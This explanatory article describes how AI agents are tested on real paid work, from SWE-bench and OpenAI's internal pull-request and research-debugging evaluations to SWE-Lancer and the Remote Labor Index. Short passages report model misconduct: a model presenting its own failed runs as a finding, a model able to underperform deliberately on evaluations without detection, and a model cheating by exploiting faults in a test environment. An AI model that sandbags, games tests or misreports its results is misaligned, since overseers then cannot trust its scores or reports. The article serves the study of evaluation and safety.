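# Testing AI agents on real work: lab pull requests, freelance jobs and internal tickets

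## What it means to test AI agents on real work

An AI agent is a language model equipped to carry out a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, until it has something to submit. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions and a place to work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together.

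Most tests of AI systems use problems written for the test. A smaller group uses work that someone once paid a person to do. The evaluator gives the agent the request and materials that person started with, then checks whether the agent's result does the job. Most of these tests concern software. Software is appealing because a programming problem can be hard to solve but easy to check by running the result, as Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *SWE-bench*.

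### One bug, from report to test

A small bug in Django, a widely used framework for building websites in the programming language Python, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Django checked every new username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported that the pattern also accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line. In Python, the closing dollar sign matches the end of a text, but it also matches just before a final newline. Grosse proposed ending the pattern with `\Z` instead, which matches only the true end.

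Grosse's report is a ticket, a recorded request for work such as a bug report or a feature request. On GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, tickets are called issues. Django's repository holds the project's files and the history of every change to them. A programmer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, a proposed change that others review before they merge it. The lines that a change adds, removes or alters are its diff. Here the diff was two altered lines, because Django had one validator for ASCII names and another for names in any script.

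To turn this into a task, an evaluator restores the repository to its state before the fix and gives the agent the ticket. The merged diff becomes the reference solution, which the agent does not see. The evaluator grades the agent's work with hidden tests, which are automated checks that the agent cannot read while it works. One test might give the validator a name that ends in a newline and check that the validator rejects it. The old code fails this test and the repaired code passes it, so it is called a fail-to-pass test. Other tests should pass both before and after the fix, such as one that checks that the validator still accepts an ordinary name. Without them, an agent could pass by making Django reject every username.

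Tests of this kind check only what the code does, however it is written. Grosse had suggested changing both ends of the pattern. During review, a developer found that the opening symbol already behaved correctly and restored it, so the merged fix differs from the one in the ticket. Both versions reject the same names, so either passes a sound test, whereas a line-by-line comparison with the reference solution would have failed Grosse's proposal.

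One complete attempt by an agent at one task is a rollout. Language models do not produce the same output every time, so an agent may solve a task on Monday and miss it on Tuesday, and evaluators usually run several rollouts per task. The commonest score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. With N tasks, nᵢ rollouts on task i, and cᵢ successes among them:

pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / nᵢ)

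If an agent attempts three tasks four times each and succeeds four times on the first, twice on the second and never on the third, its pass@1 is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 50%.

Other scores reward persistence or reliability. An agent that solves a task 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025), which covers the tests and risks of those two models, OpenAI prefers pass@1 for coding because a working engineer has to make the change without knowing the correct tests in advance, and so cannot submit a dozen versions and keep the one that passes. OpenAI also warns that its error bars can look narrower than they should on very small test sets, because its method resamples the attempts at each problem and so captures the variation between attempts but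 not all of the variation between problems.

### Why evaluators turned to real work

The same document shows a more traditional kind of test becoming less useful. OpenAI took 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from the question bank it uses to interview research engineers. Both new models scored near-perfectly on the coding problems. That test seemed saturated to OpenAI, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish good models from better ones. On the multiple-choice questions, every model since the earlier o1 had scored about the same.

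Interviews work for people because someone who can solve a hard problem in an hour can usually do the rest of the job as well. OpenAI declined to assume the same of its models. It wrote that interview questions take about an hour, whereas real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year, and that doing well on the questions does not necessarily mean a model can do the research. The scores support this view, with o3 succeeding on 44% of tasks built from OpenAI's own pull requests.

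The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world, according to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) offer some reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do rather than by a human standard, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

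Using real work deals fairly well with the problem of defining what counts as finished, since an employer or client has already decided. It helps less with other problems. An evaluator who takes only jobs that come with automated tests is still choosing what is easy to grade, and anyone who can get hold of the tasks can still train an agent to pass them.

Hong and her co-authors tried the approach on their own jobs at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the group gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's work, with roughly the context that a new employee would receive and one attempt per task without human help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, but Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra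 ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, an error that an interview question would probably not have caught.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models. Again, no model met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. Eleven tasks from one small employer are weak evidence about jobs in general. Tasks from real work can also become too easy to be useful tests. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

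### SWE-bench, the template from 2023

The method in the Django example comes from SWE-bench, and the username bug is one of its tasks. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python repositories. They kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue, and changed the project's test files, a sign that the contributor had written tests for the fix. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded pull requests where no test went from failing to passing, or where the code failed to install or run. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

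Each task consists of a public issue, the code before the fix, and the tests that came with the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the reference solution changes about 33 of them. Each task also has further tests, a median of 51, to check that the change has not broken anything else.

The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files that looked relevant and the model wrote its change from those, so it was not working as an agent in the present sense. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the files the human had edited, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%. By early 2026 the best models scored above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks engineers had checked by hand, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it.

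The filters skew which changes remain, since a change that comes with its own tests is tidier than most. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) observe in *REAP* that test sets built from issues lean towards bug fixes, whereas programmers' requests at work include refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), migrations and new features in comparable proportions. Developers also write issues to explain things to each other, while people typing requests to a coding assistant are terser and assume it knows the company's jargon.

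### Where evaluators find paid work

Later evaluations used the same format but took their tasks mainly from three other kinds of source. One is an AI lab's own code changes and bugs, such as the pull requests OpenAI used. These tasks give the most direct evidence of whether a model could do the work of the people who build such models, and their solutions are in a private codebase.

Freelance jobs have a price, so OpenAI's SWE-Lancer can report an agent's performance as the total amount clients paid freelancers for the tasks the agent completed.

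Companies also have many tickets and requests from their own staff. For Meta's Harvest test set, Jha and colleagues took requests word for word from messages that developers typed to a coding assistant. Tests built from this source closely match one workplace, including its programming languages, the way its staff phrase things and its monorepo, a single very large repository that holds most of an organisation's code.

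### Four demands that conflict

An evaluator wants a test to be realistic, with the tools and conditions of the actual job. It should be repeatable, so that every agent faces the same task and a second run gives about the same score. The solutions should stay secret. Their presence in a model's training data is called contamination, and an agent finding them during the test is called solution leakage. Outsiders should be able to check the result, ideally by running the test themselves. Nobody has yet built a test that fully meets all four criteria, because improving a test on one tends to make it worse on another.

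More realistic tests can be harder to repeat. The most realistic test of a coding assistant is to give two versions to working programmers and compare how well they do with each. Jha and colleagues point out that this takes weeks to produce a statistically significant result and that the weaker version may annoy its users in the meantime. A company can instead run the new agent alongside the old one on live requests without showing users its output. This avoids annoying them, but the codebase and the model's outputs vary from run to run, so nobody can reproduce the result. SWE-Lancer had a smaller version of the same problem. Its tasks originally required an internet connection, as a freelancer's work normally does, and this was a main source of variation in the scores. OpenAI removed the requirement in July 2025.

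Realistic working conditions can also expose the answers to a test. Programmers look things up all day, but an agent with web access may find the published fix and copy it, in which case its score measures its ability to search. Blocking web access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, since nearly every employee can use the web at work.

The sharpest conflict is between secrecy and openness. Anyone can download SWE-bench, inspect a doubtful task and rerun a published score, but anyone can also train a model on it, on purpose or by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number of the username task, wrote out the bug report and the fix, down to the line numbers. Harvest uses Meta's private code, so models from other companies are unlikely to have trained on it, but Meta cannot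 release the tasks. Jha and colleagues published their method and the instructions they gave to their filtering models, so another company can build a similar test but cannot check Meta's numbers.

How much each demand matters depends on who will use the score. A company choosing between two models for its own programmers needs realism and repeatability but can do without outside inspection. When a lab cites a score as evidence that its model is safe to release, the lack of outside inspection is a serious weakness because the lab is asking the public to believe the score.

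### The order of the work

Building such a test follows roughly the same order whatever the source. The evaluator first chooses where the tasks will come from, which determines much of what must stay secret and what can be open. The evaluator then rebuilds the environment in which the person did the job, so that the code runs and each rollout starts from the same state. This is easy for a two-line fix in Django but can be nearly impossible in a monorepo whose tools expire within weeks. The next step is to set up grading, with hidden tests where the work allows them and human or AI judges otherwise. Before interpreting the score, the evaluator must also keep the reference solution out of the agent's reach, both in training and during the run, and, if the work belongs to a company or a client, protect confidential material without making the result impossible to check.

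## Turning an AI lab's pull requests and research bugs into tasks

OpenAI tests models on its own engineers' work mainly for safety reasons. A model that could do the job of the people who build models might speed up AI development a great deal, including work on its own successors. OpenAI calls this risk AI self-improvement and tracks it, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what precautions a new model needs. A model that reaches the High level in any of these categories needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes High for self-improvement as the equivalent of "a performant mid-career research engineer".

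Research engineers write the code that runs experiments and repair it when it breaks, and OpenAI has turned both parts of the job into tests. OpenAI PRs and the later Monorepo-Bench test whether an agent can make the kind of code change that OpenAI's employees make. OpenAI-Proof Q&A and the later Internal Research Debugging Evaluation test whether it can find the cause of a problem that once held up OpenAI's researchers.

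### One pull request, step by step

OpenAI turns a pull request into a task much as SWE-bench does with the Django fix, but the agent receives a prompt written for the task instead of the original ticket. People write the prompts, the hidden tests and a set of hints. The agent edits the files with command-line tools and Python, and succeeds only if all of the task's tests pass. It cannot browse the web, because OpenAI does not want its internal code to leak.

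An invented example shows how much work it takes to turn a pull request into a task. Suppose a lab trains a language model for several weeks, and machines sometimes fail. Every few hours the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model that a failed run can restart from. The program's data loader feeds text to the model in a fixed order. An engineer discovers that the loader goes back to the first example after every restart, so the model trains on the early text again and may never reach the rest. Her pull request saves the loader's position with the checkpoint and skips ahead to it on restart. The diff changes 60 lines in three files. Her full description reads: "Fixes the resume thing from Tuesday. Also handles old ckpts."

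Restoring the code is the simplest step. The agent gets the last version before the merge, in which the loader still restarts from the beginning.

The prompt takes more thought. The engineer's description was enough for colleagues who had been there on Tuesday, but an agent would learn almost nothing from it. The prompt writer first has to state that a restarted run should continue with the example that would have come next. The writer also has to recover decisions that the engineer and her reviewer made in conversation. For instance, old checkpoints contain no loader position, so the program could either refuse to load them or start the loader from the beginning and print a warning. Both are reasonable, and the engineer chose the warning because two long runs were already under way. If a hidden test checks for that choice, the prompt has to mention it. If the tests start a run with a new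 option that she called `--resume-data`, the prompt also has to give that name, since the agent could not guess it.

A prompt can also reveal too much. "Save the loader's position in the checkpoint and skip to it on restart" is accurate, but it means the agent doesn't have to find where the position gets lost. Naming the three files would make the task even easier, and a hint might too. When a prompt is written specifically for the task, the difficulty depends partly on how much the writer, who has seen the answer, decides to reveal. SWE-bench mostly avoids this choice by using the public issue as its author wrote it, but some issues don't contain enough information to solve the task. OpenAI lists underspecified problem statements among the faults that SWE-bench Verified was meant to fix.

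The agent might then search the code for "checkpoint", read the function that saves checkpoints, and notice that it leaves out the loader's position. It might write a fix and test it by deliberately interrupting a short training job. It has to decide for itself when the task is done.

The main hidden test could be four lines long:

```python
full  = train(steps=100)
first = train(steps=40, save_to="ckpt")
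rest  = train(steps=60, resume_from="ckpt")
assert first + rest == full
```

In this sketch, `train` returns a list of the examples the model was trained on, in order. The test passes if an interrupted run uses the same examples as an uninterrupted one. It is a fail-to-pass test, and it does not depend on how the program stores its position.

A test based on the engineer's diff can reject correct solutions. For example, `assert checkpoint["position"] == 1280` passes her code because she stored the number of examples, and 40 steps of 32 examples make 1,280. An agent that stored the number of steps instead would write 40, resume in exactly the right place, and fail. The tests also should not assume the names of her helper functions, the file that holds the new code, or the wording of the warning. Tests can also be too lenient. One that only checked whether a restarted run finishes without crashing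 would pass the old code.

Finally, the evaluator combines the results, and the agent passes only if every test does. If the agent repairs the restart but its program crashes on old checkpoints, it scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. A reviewer at work would probably have asked for one more fix and then merged the change. The rule also makes tasks with many requirements much harder. If an agent meets each requirement 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will pass a task with three requirements about 73% of the time and a task with ten only 35% of the time. The rule is sensible for deciding whether anyone could merge the work unchecked, but it understates how useful the agent would be to an engineer who is willing to read what it wrote.

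### From 44% to a saturated test

In April 2025, o3 scored 44% on OpenAI PRs and o4-mini scored 39%. A version of o3 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored 71% on SWE-bench Verified. The two test sets differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause. From results like these, OpenAI concluded that the models could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks but did poorly on more realistic or open-ended ones, so they fell short of High.

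Older models scored lower on this test than they should have because OpenAI had graded a minority of the tasks incorrectly. It fixed the fault only for o3-mini and later models, and took its scores for o1 and GPT-4o from earlier system cards. OpenAI estimated that corrected grading might raise those scores by 1 to 5 percentage points, which it did not consider significant. That is small compared with the progress between model generations, but o3 and o4-mini differ by only five points.

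o3-mini scored low for a different reason. OpenAI suspected that it followed instructions poorly and had trouble calling its tools in the required format. A model with these problems may be able to repair the data loader but still fail because it cannot correctly call the tool that opens the file.

OpenAI kept using the test for the rest of the year. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reported that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, had the highest score up to then, and described its gains across all the self-improvement tests as modest. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for long coding jobs, scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the specialisation had apparently not helped with this kind of work.

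By March 2026, when OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, Monorepo-Bench had replaced OpenAI PRs. OpenAI describes the procedure in almost the same words, but the tasks may not be the same. It had said that it took the tasks for OpenAI PRs directly from internal pull requests, whereas it describes those in Monorepo-Bench as "pull-request style contributions" to a large internal repository. It also changed its label for the ability being tested, from real-world machine-learning research to software engineering and research engineering. The new label seems more accurate, because the loader repair matters to research but is ordinary programming.

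GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 59.33% of Monorepo-Bench, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed 54.00%. OpenAI has not said that the tasks stayed the same after o3 scored 44%, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 15-point lead over o3 may partly reflect a change in the test.

Four months later, in July, OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the test was "becoming saturated" but gave no score. This is a little surprising, because the best model had recently failed four tasks in ten. Later models may have improved quickly, but a test can also stop distinguishing between models while their scores are still well below 100%. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored only slightly above the other models in OpenAI's comparison, and any task with a faulty prompt or an unfair hidden test lowers the highest score a model can reach.

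### Problems that took a team more than a day

Suppose nobody has found the loader bug. The team sees only that the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, drops after every restart, while results on new text have stopped improving. The cause could be a corrupted batch of data, a failing chip or a mistake in the evaluation code. After four days, someone realises that the model is training again on old text, which it now predicts better, and the team fixes the bug in an afternoon.

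OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems of roughly this kind from OpenAI's history, including unexpected drops in performance, strange training metrics and subtle programming errors. Each took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, hence the name, and delayed a major project by at least a day. Some influenced the outcome of large training runs and product launches. The agent has to identify and explain the cause of each problem. It works in a container, an isolated copy of a computing environment, with access to the code and to files left over from the original runs.

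Models scored very low. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a best score of 2%, from gpt-5-thinking. By March 2026 the best score was 8.33%, which OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2-Codex. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 4.16%, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 7.5%.

The test has 20 problems, so a single pass can only give a multiple of 5%, and these figures must be averages over several passes. The record is about 1.7 solved problems per pass. GPT-5.4 mini's lead over the larger model is two-thirds of a problem, which probably means nothing, especially as the larger model was ahead on Monorepo-Bench.

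GPT-5.4 Thinking could make 59% of the code changes but solve only 4% of the diagnoses. In July, OpenAI said a review had found that some of the problems "were not solvable under test conditions", which made the overall results harder to interpret. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that models could carry out an engineer's decisions but could rarely work out what had gone wrong.

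OpenAI did not say how many problems this affected, or why. The people who solved them may have used something the agent doesn't have. For example, the team with the loader bug might have found it by restarting the run on a thousand chips with extra logging, which an agent with only a folder of old logs cannot do. The decisive clue might also have been in a conversation between two colleagues, or in a file that someone has since deleted.

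The effect on the scores depends on the number of bad problems. If *u* of the 20 problems had no findable answer, and a model's reported score is *s*, then its success rate on the problems that it could have solved is:

s × 20 / (20 − u)

If five of the problems were impossible, excluding them would raise the record score from 8.33% to 11.1%. Excluding ten would raise it to 16.7%, and excluding fifteen to 33.3%. So if no more than half the set was defective, the models of early 2026 were still poor at these diagnoses. But we can't tell from the published scores whether more than half was defective. We can infer only that at least two problems were solvable, because the best model solved more than one per pass on average. Comparisons between models suffer less, because every model was given the same impossible problems. The main drawback is that nobody can tell how far 8.33% was from the best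 possible result.

Such a fault matters more in a safety test than in an ordinary benchmark, because an impossible problem makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. The old grading fault in OpenAI PRs had the same effect. OpenAI used these scores to rule out that a model had reached High. In March 2026 it judged GPT-5.4 Thinking to be below High based on three tests: Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A and MLE-Bench, a set of public machine-learning competitions. By July it had replaced or revised all three. The judgement has held up fairly well, because OpenAI also placed the more capable GPT-5.6 models below High using the new tests.

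### Forty-one bugs and six audits

OpenAI replaced OpenAI-Proof Q&A with the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which it had already run alongside Monorepo-Bench for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The evaluation consists of 41 real bugs from research experiments inside OpenAI, each of which originally took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. The agent has to find and resolve the bug rather than only explain it.

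OpenAI gives two reasons for its interest in debugging. Bugs waste computing power and delay researchers in learning whether an idea works, so a model that finds them quickly could speed up research dramatically. Debugging may also be one of the first research skills models acquire, because it often means searching through a lot of information, which suits a model, and does not require building new infrastructure first.

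The evaluation also includes six tasks in alignment auditing, which means checking whether a model has learned to do things its developers did not intend. The tasks come from earlier experiments in which OpenAI's researchers found either a misbehaving model or a bad training environment. A bad environment might, for example, give full marks to a coding model that deletes the tests it was supposed to pass. The agent has to rediscover the problem without being told what to look for. In ordinary debugging, somebody has at least noticed a crash or a strange curve. But a model that exploits a faulty reward often produces excellent training curves, so the agent has to question an experiment that seems to be going well.

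In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra both did meaningfully better at debugging than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. In September, GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol and scored 78.05%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs, so each bug changes the score by 2.4 points and the margin of error is wide.

This figure is about nine times the 8.33% of six months earlier, but the two aren't directly comparable because the problems differed in difficulty. Each of the older problems had taken a team more than a day, and some were impossible, whereas some of the newer ones took a researcher only a few hours. The improvements from GPT-5.5 to Sol and from Sol to Astra are better evidence of progress because OpenAI compared those models on the same test.

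OpenAI says that 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs, is below its indicative threshold for High, the score at which this test would begin to suggest that a model had reached that level. The threshold must therefore be at least 33 bugs. It is hard to judge whether that is reasonable without knowing how many a mid-career research engineer would solve. Somebody had solved every bug before it entered the set, but those people were presumably often working on the experiment at the time and could ask colleagues about it. An engineer from another team, working alone with the same files as the agent, might well solve fewer than 32.

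OpenAI has measured human performance on other tests. For one on faulty laboratory procedures in biology, it had 12 PhD experts answer the questions and used the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. OpenAI doesn't mention a human baseline in its descriptions of the pull-request and debugging tests. Having a few engineers attempt the 41 bugs under the agent's conditions would be slow and expensive, but it would also reveal any problems that can't be solved from the files provided, which is the fault that spoiled OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

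Crossing the threshold would not prove that a model could replace an engineer, but OpenAI might still treat the model as High. It did so in cybersecurity with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which met the threshold on each of OpenAI's three cyber tests. OpenAI said it was not certain the model had the relevant abilities, but treated it as High because it could no longer rule them out.

Using a low score to rule out a risk also assumes that the model was trying. OpenAI reports that when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. Those experiments don't show that it did so on the debugging tasks, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Still, this ability weakens any argument that a low score means a low risk.

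METR, an outside research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks. It caught the model cheating unusually often, for instance by exploiting faults in the test environment, and did not consider the measurement robust. According to OpenAI, METR instead relied on other results and on incident reports that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. This judgment offers limited reassurance, since a model could match a good mid-career engineer long before it could run a laboratory by itself.

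### A code change and a diagnosis as units of work

The loader bug could have become either kind of task, and the two versions would test quite different skills. In the pull-request version, the prompt includes the requirement that restarted runs continue where they stopped. Somebody else has already noticed the symptom, traced its cause and decided it was worth fixing. The agent still has to find its way around a large codebase, change the right lines without breaking others, and handle the cases described in the prompt. In the diagnosis version, the agent starts with a strange curve and has to eliminate most of the many possible explanations, though writing the fix may be trivial once it finds the cause.

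A high score on code changes is therefore good evidence that an engineer could hand the agent well-described jobs, but much weaker evidence that the agent could be left in charge of a training run overnight, when nobody is there to describe any problem that comes up.

Code changes are easier to grade than written diagnoses, because a good hidden test can check any number of attempts with almost no extra work. A grader has to compare a diagnosis with the explanation that the team eventually reached, which is not always simple. An agent might answer that something is wrong with the restart procedure, which is true but too vague to act on, or it might list five suspects and put the loader third. The evaluator has to decide how specific an answer must be and how many guesses the agent may make, and a generous rule could raise the score considerably.

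The answer key may also be wrong. A team that is losing a day of computing time on thousands of chips will often change several things at once. If the problem then disappears, the team may credit the wrong change, and an agent that finds the real cause will fail the task. Requiring a repair, as the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation does, can help when the experiment is small enough to repeat, because the evaluator can apply the agent's repair and see whether the symptom goes away. This is impractical for a problem that appears only in the third week of a large training run. OpenAI does not explain in its cards how it decides that a bug has been resolved.

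A code-change task needs a working copy of one version of the repository, while a diagnosis task needs whatever evidence the researchers used. The evaluator often does not know in advance which evidence that was. Saving too little can make the problem impossible, but if the evaluator saves only the log files that turned out to matter, the agent no longer has to search for them, and searching was most of the work.

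Neither kind of task tests the decisions that come before the code. By the time a pull request or a research bug exists, somebody has already decided that the change was worth making or the experiment worth running. Researchers also have to choose a question, design an experiment that could answer it, and abandon ideas that aren't working. These decisions leave little in a repository that an evaluator could turn into a test, and there is usually no correct answer to compare with, because nobody knows what would have happened if the team had tried something else. The High threshold refers to a research engineer, whose job includes some of these decisions, so a model could make every change and solve every bug in OpenAI's tests without OpenAI knowing whether it had reached the threshold.

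OpenAI's newer tests cover some of this ground by giving the agent a goal and leaving the method open. In KernelGen 1P, the agent writes and speeds up kernels, the low-level programs that do a chip's calculations, for hardware that OpenAI designed itself. In NanoGPT, it has to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. The score is the fraction of the original training time that it saves:

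score = (t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline

The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it trains the model in a little over a quarter of the time. OpenAI cautions that success at this scale does not demonstrate an ability to design and run a frontier model's training.

PostTrainBench Lite leaves the most to the agent's judgement. The agent has five hours, one graphics chip and an internet connection to make a small, partly trained model better at a given benchmark. It chooses the data, training method and experiments. The score is zero if the model does not improve and one if it matches a version already trained to follow instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 at this, but OpenAI found that they often relied on a narrow set of strategies. At higher reasoning effort, both they and earlier models sometimes tuned their work so closely to the evaluation that the results got worse,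 which OpenAI called a poor research decision. A test built from finished pull requests would be unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake, because the engineers who wrote the pull requests had already chosen what to aim for.

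## Using paid freelance jobs, and what their prices show

OpenAI pays its engineers a salary, so its pull requests have no individual prices, but freelancers often agree a price for each job. On Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, a client describes some work, people offer to do it, and the client pays one of them to deliver it. An evaluator who collects these jobs gets the request, the finished work and the price paid for each one.

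Two evaluations use paid freelance jobs. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer covers software work for a single company. The Remote Labor Index covers many kinds of work that people do on a computer, from jewellery design to animated advertisements.

### Fixing an expenses app

Expensify makes an open-source app for recording and reclaiming business expenses, and hires freelancers through Upwork to work on it. According to Expensify, SWE-Lancer contains 1,488 of these freelance tasks, worth $1,000,000 in total. They range from simple bug fixes at $250 to complex features at $32,000.

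In a coding task, the agent gets the ticket and the code as it was before the repair, as in SWE-bench, but it is graded with end-to-end tests, which run the whole app and use it as a customer would. OpenAI had professional software engineers write these tests by hand, and each set went through three independent reviews. Suppose the total on an expense report stays the same after a user deletes an expense. To test the repair, a program that controls a web browser could log in, enter a $12 lunch and a $30 taxi, delete the taxi, and read the total on the screen. The agent passes if the total is $12.

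A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself, so it might pass because the function that adds up expenses works. The end-to-end test catches the remaining bug, which is that the customer still sees $42 because the page never reloads the total.

Expensify also prefers end-to-end tests because, it says, models can pass unit tests by memorising patterns. This reason is less convincing, because the app's code is public and a model that had memorised the original fix would pass an end-to-end test too.

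End-to-end tests are slow and have many parts that can break. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, an independent version that runs on the UK government's open-source testing software, leaves out three of its 198 coding tasks because of faults. Rebuilding the app, starting it and running the browser takes three to four minutes. By default, the agent has a tool that runs the same steps, so it can test a fix before submitting it, as a freelancer would.

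### Choosing between proposals

Before Expensify hires a freelancer, a manager reads the proposals for the job and picks one. In SWE-Lancer's management tasks, the agent receives the original proposals and the code, and it succeeds if it picks the same proposal the manager did. For the expenses bug, one freelancer might propose recalculating the total after every change, and another might propose reloading the whole page after every deletion.

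These tasks are easy to grade, but the manager's choice isn't always the only good one. Two proposals may be equally sound, and the manager may have picked the one that arrived earlier or came from someone whose work they knew. An agent that picks the other gets no credit. But guessing works much better here than in coding. With four proposals, random guesses would match the manager a quarter of the time, while random code edits would fix almost nothing.

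This makes it hard to compare the two kinds of task. Inspect Evals lists GPT-4o's original scores as 37% on management and 8% on coding. Expensify suggests, from the same pattern, that AI may join software teams as an adviser before it joins as a programmer. That may be right, but some of the 37% is presumably luck. Scores can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI found that o4-mini struggled with management tasks because it didn't submit its choices in the required format.

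The prices of management tasks are odd too. OpenAI describes each task's price as the amount freelancers received for solving it. An agent that picks the right proposal for a $1,000 repair therefore seems to get credit for $1,000, although it wrote no code and nobody paid the manager that much for choosing.

### Solving more tasks and earning less

Published dollar totals for SWE-Lancer refer to different sets of tasks. Expensify reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, earned $403,000 of the $1,000,000 available on the full set. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on a smaller set called Diamond. The July 2025 version of Diamond, which runs offline, has a maximum payout of $453,800. Inspect Evals counts 198 coding tasks and 265 management tasks in Diamond.

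On Diamond's coding tasks, the most accurate model was a version of o3 that could browse the web and lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It solved 55% and earned $76,250. The o3 version OpenAI was preparing to release, tested without browsing, solved a smaller share but earned $86,100. Both amounts appear to cover coding only, so dividing them by $453,800, which includes the management tasks, would understate the models' performance. The amounts also can't be compared with Claude's $403,000.

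An agent can solve more tasks and earn less if the ones it solves are cheaper. Take three jobs priced at $250, $250 and $1,000. An agent that completes the two small ones has solved 67% of the tasks and earned $500. An agent that completes only the large one has solved 33% and earned $1,000. In general:

share of money earned = share of tasks solved × (average price of solved tasks ÷ average price of all tasks)

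If the browsing version solved 55% of 198 tasks, it solved about 109 and earned an average of $700 for each. The other version solved fewer but earned $9,850 more in total, so its average must have been above $790. This is weak evidence of which version was better at programming, because a few expensive features could account for the whole difference in earnings.

Expensive jobs can make a dollar total very unstable. At Expensify's prices, one $32,000 feature counts for as much as 128 of the smallest bug fixes. Imagine a test with one such feature and 100 fixes at $250. The feature is worth 56% of the money, so an agent's earnings depend mainly on whether it happens to succeed at that one job. A standard formula gives the number of equally priced jobs that would produce an equally stable result, where p is the price of each job:

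effective number of jobs = (Σ p)² ÷ Σ p²

For these 101 jobs, the answer is about three. SWE-Lancer's prices are probably less uneven, but an evaluator who reports dollars should at least also report the number of solved tasks.

### Buying 550 finished projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index to test a wider range of work. In one project, a client wants to see how an existing engagement ring would look with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends, instead of its rectangular one. The freelancer has to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. In another project, a tree-care company needs an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds and supplies only a recording of the voiceover.

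To collect projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that did not suit a standardised test, such as work that requires physical presence, a team, or months of waiting to see whether it succeeded. They advertised a job in each of the remaining 43 categories and bought examples of past work from the freelancers they hired, for $41 on average. The 358 freelancers, who had done an average of 89 earlier Upwork jobs each, supplied 550 projects. After several rounds of checking and cleaning, the final set had 240 projects in 23 categories. A few dozen of these came from other sources, mostly people whose work the researchers had found online and who gave permission to use it.

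Every project consists of a brief, any input files, and the work the professional delivered. The professionals reported how long each project took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because some projects took more than 100 hours and the most expensive cost over $10,000. The whole set is worth $143,991.

The main score is the automation rate, the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Human evaluators judge this by whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. There is no partial credit, so a ring design with the right stone but clumsy prongs scores the same as no submission.

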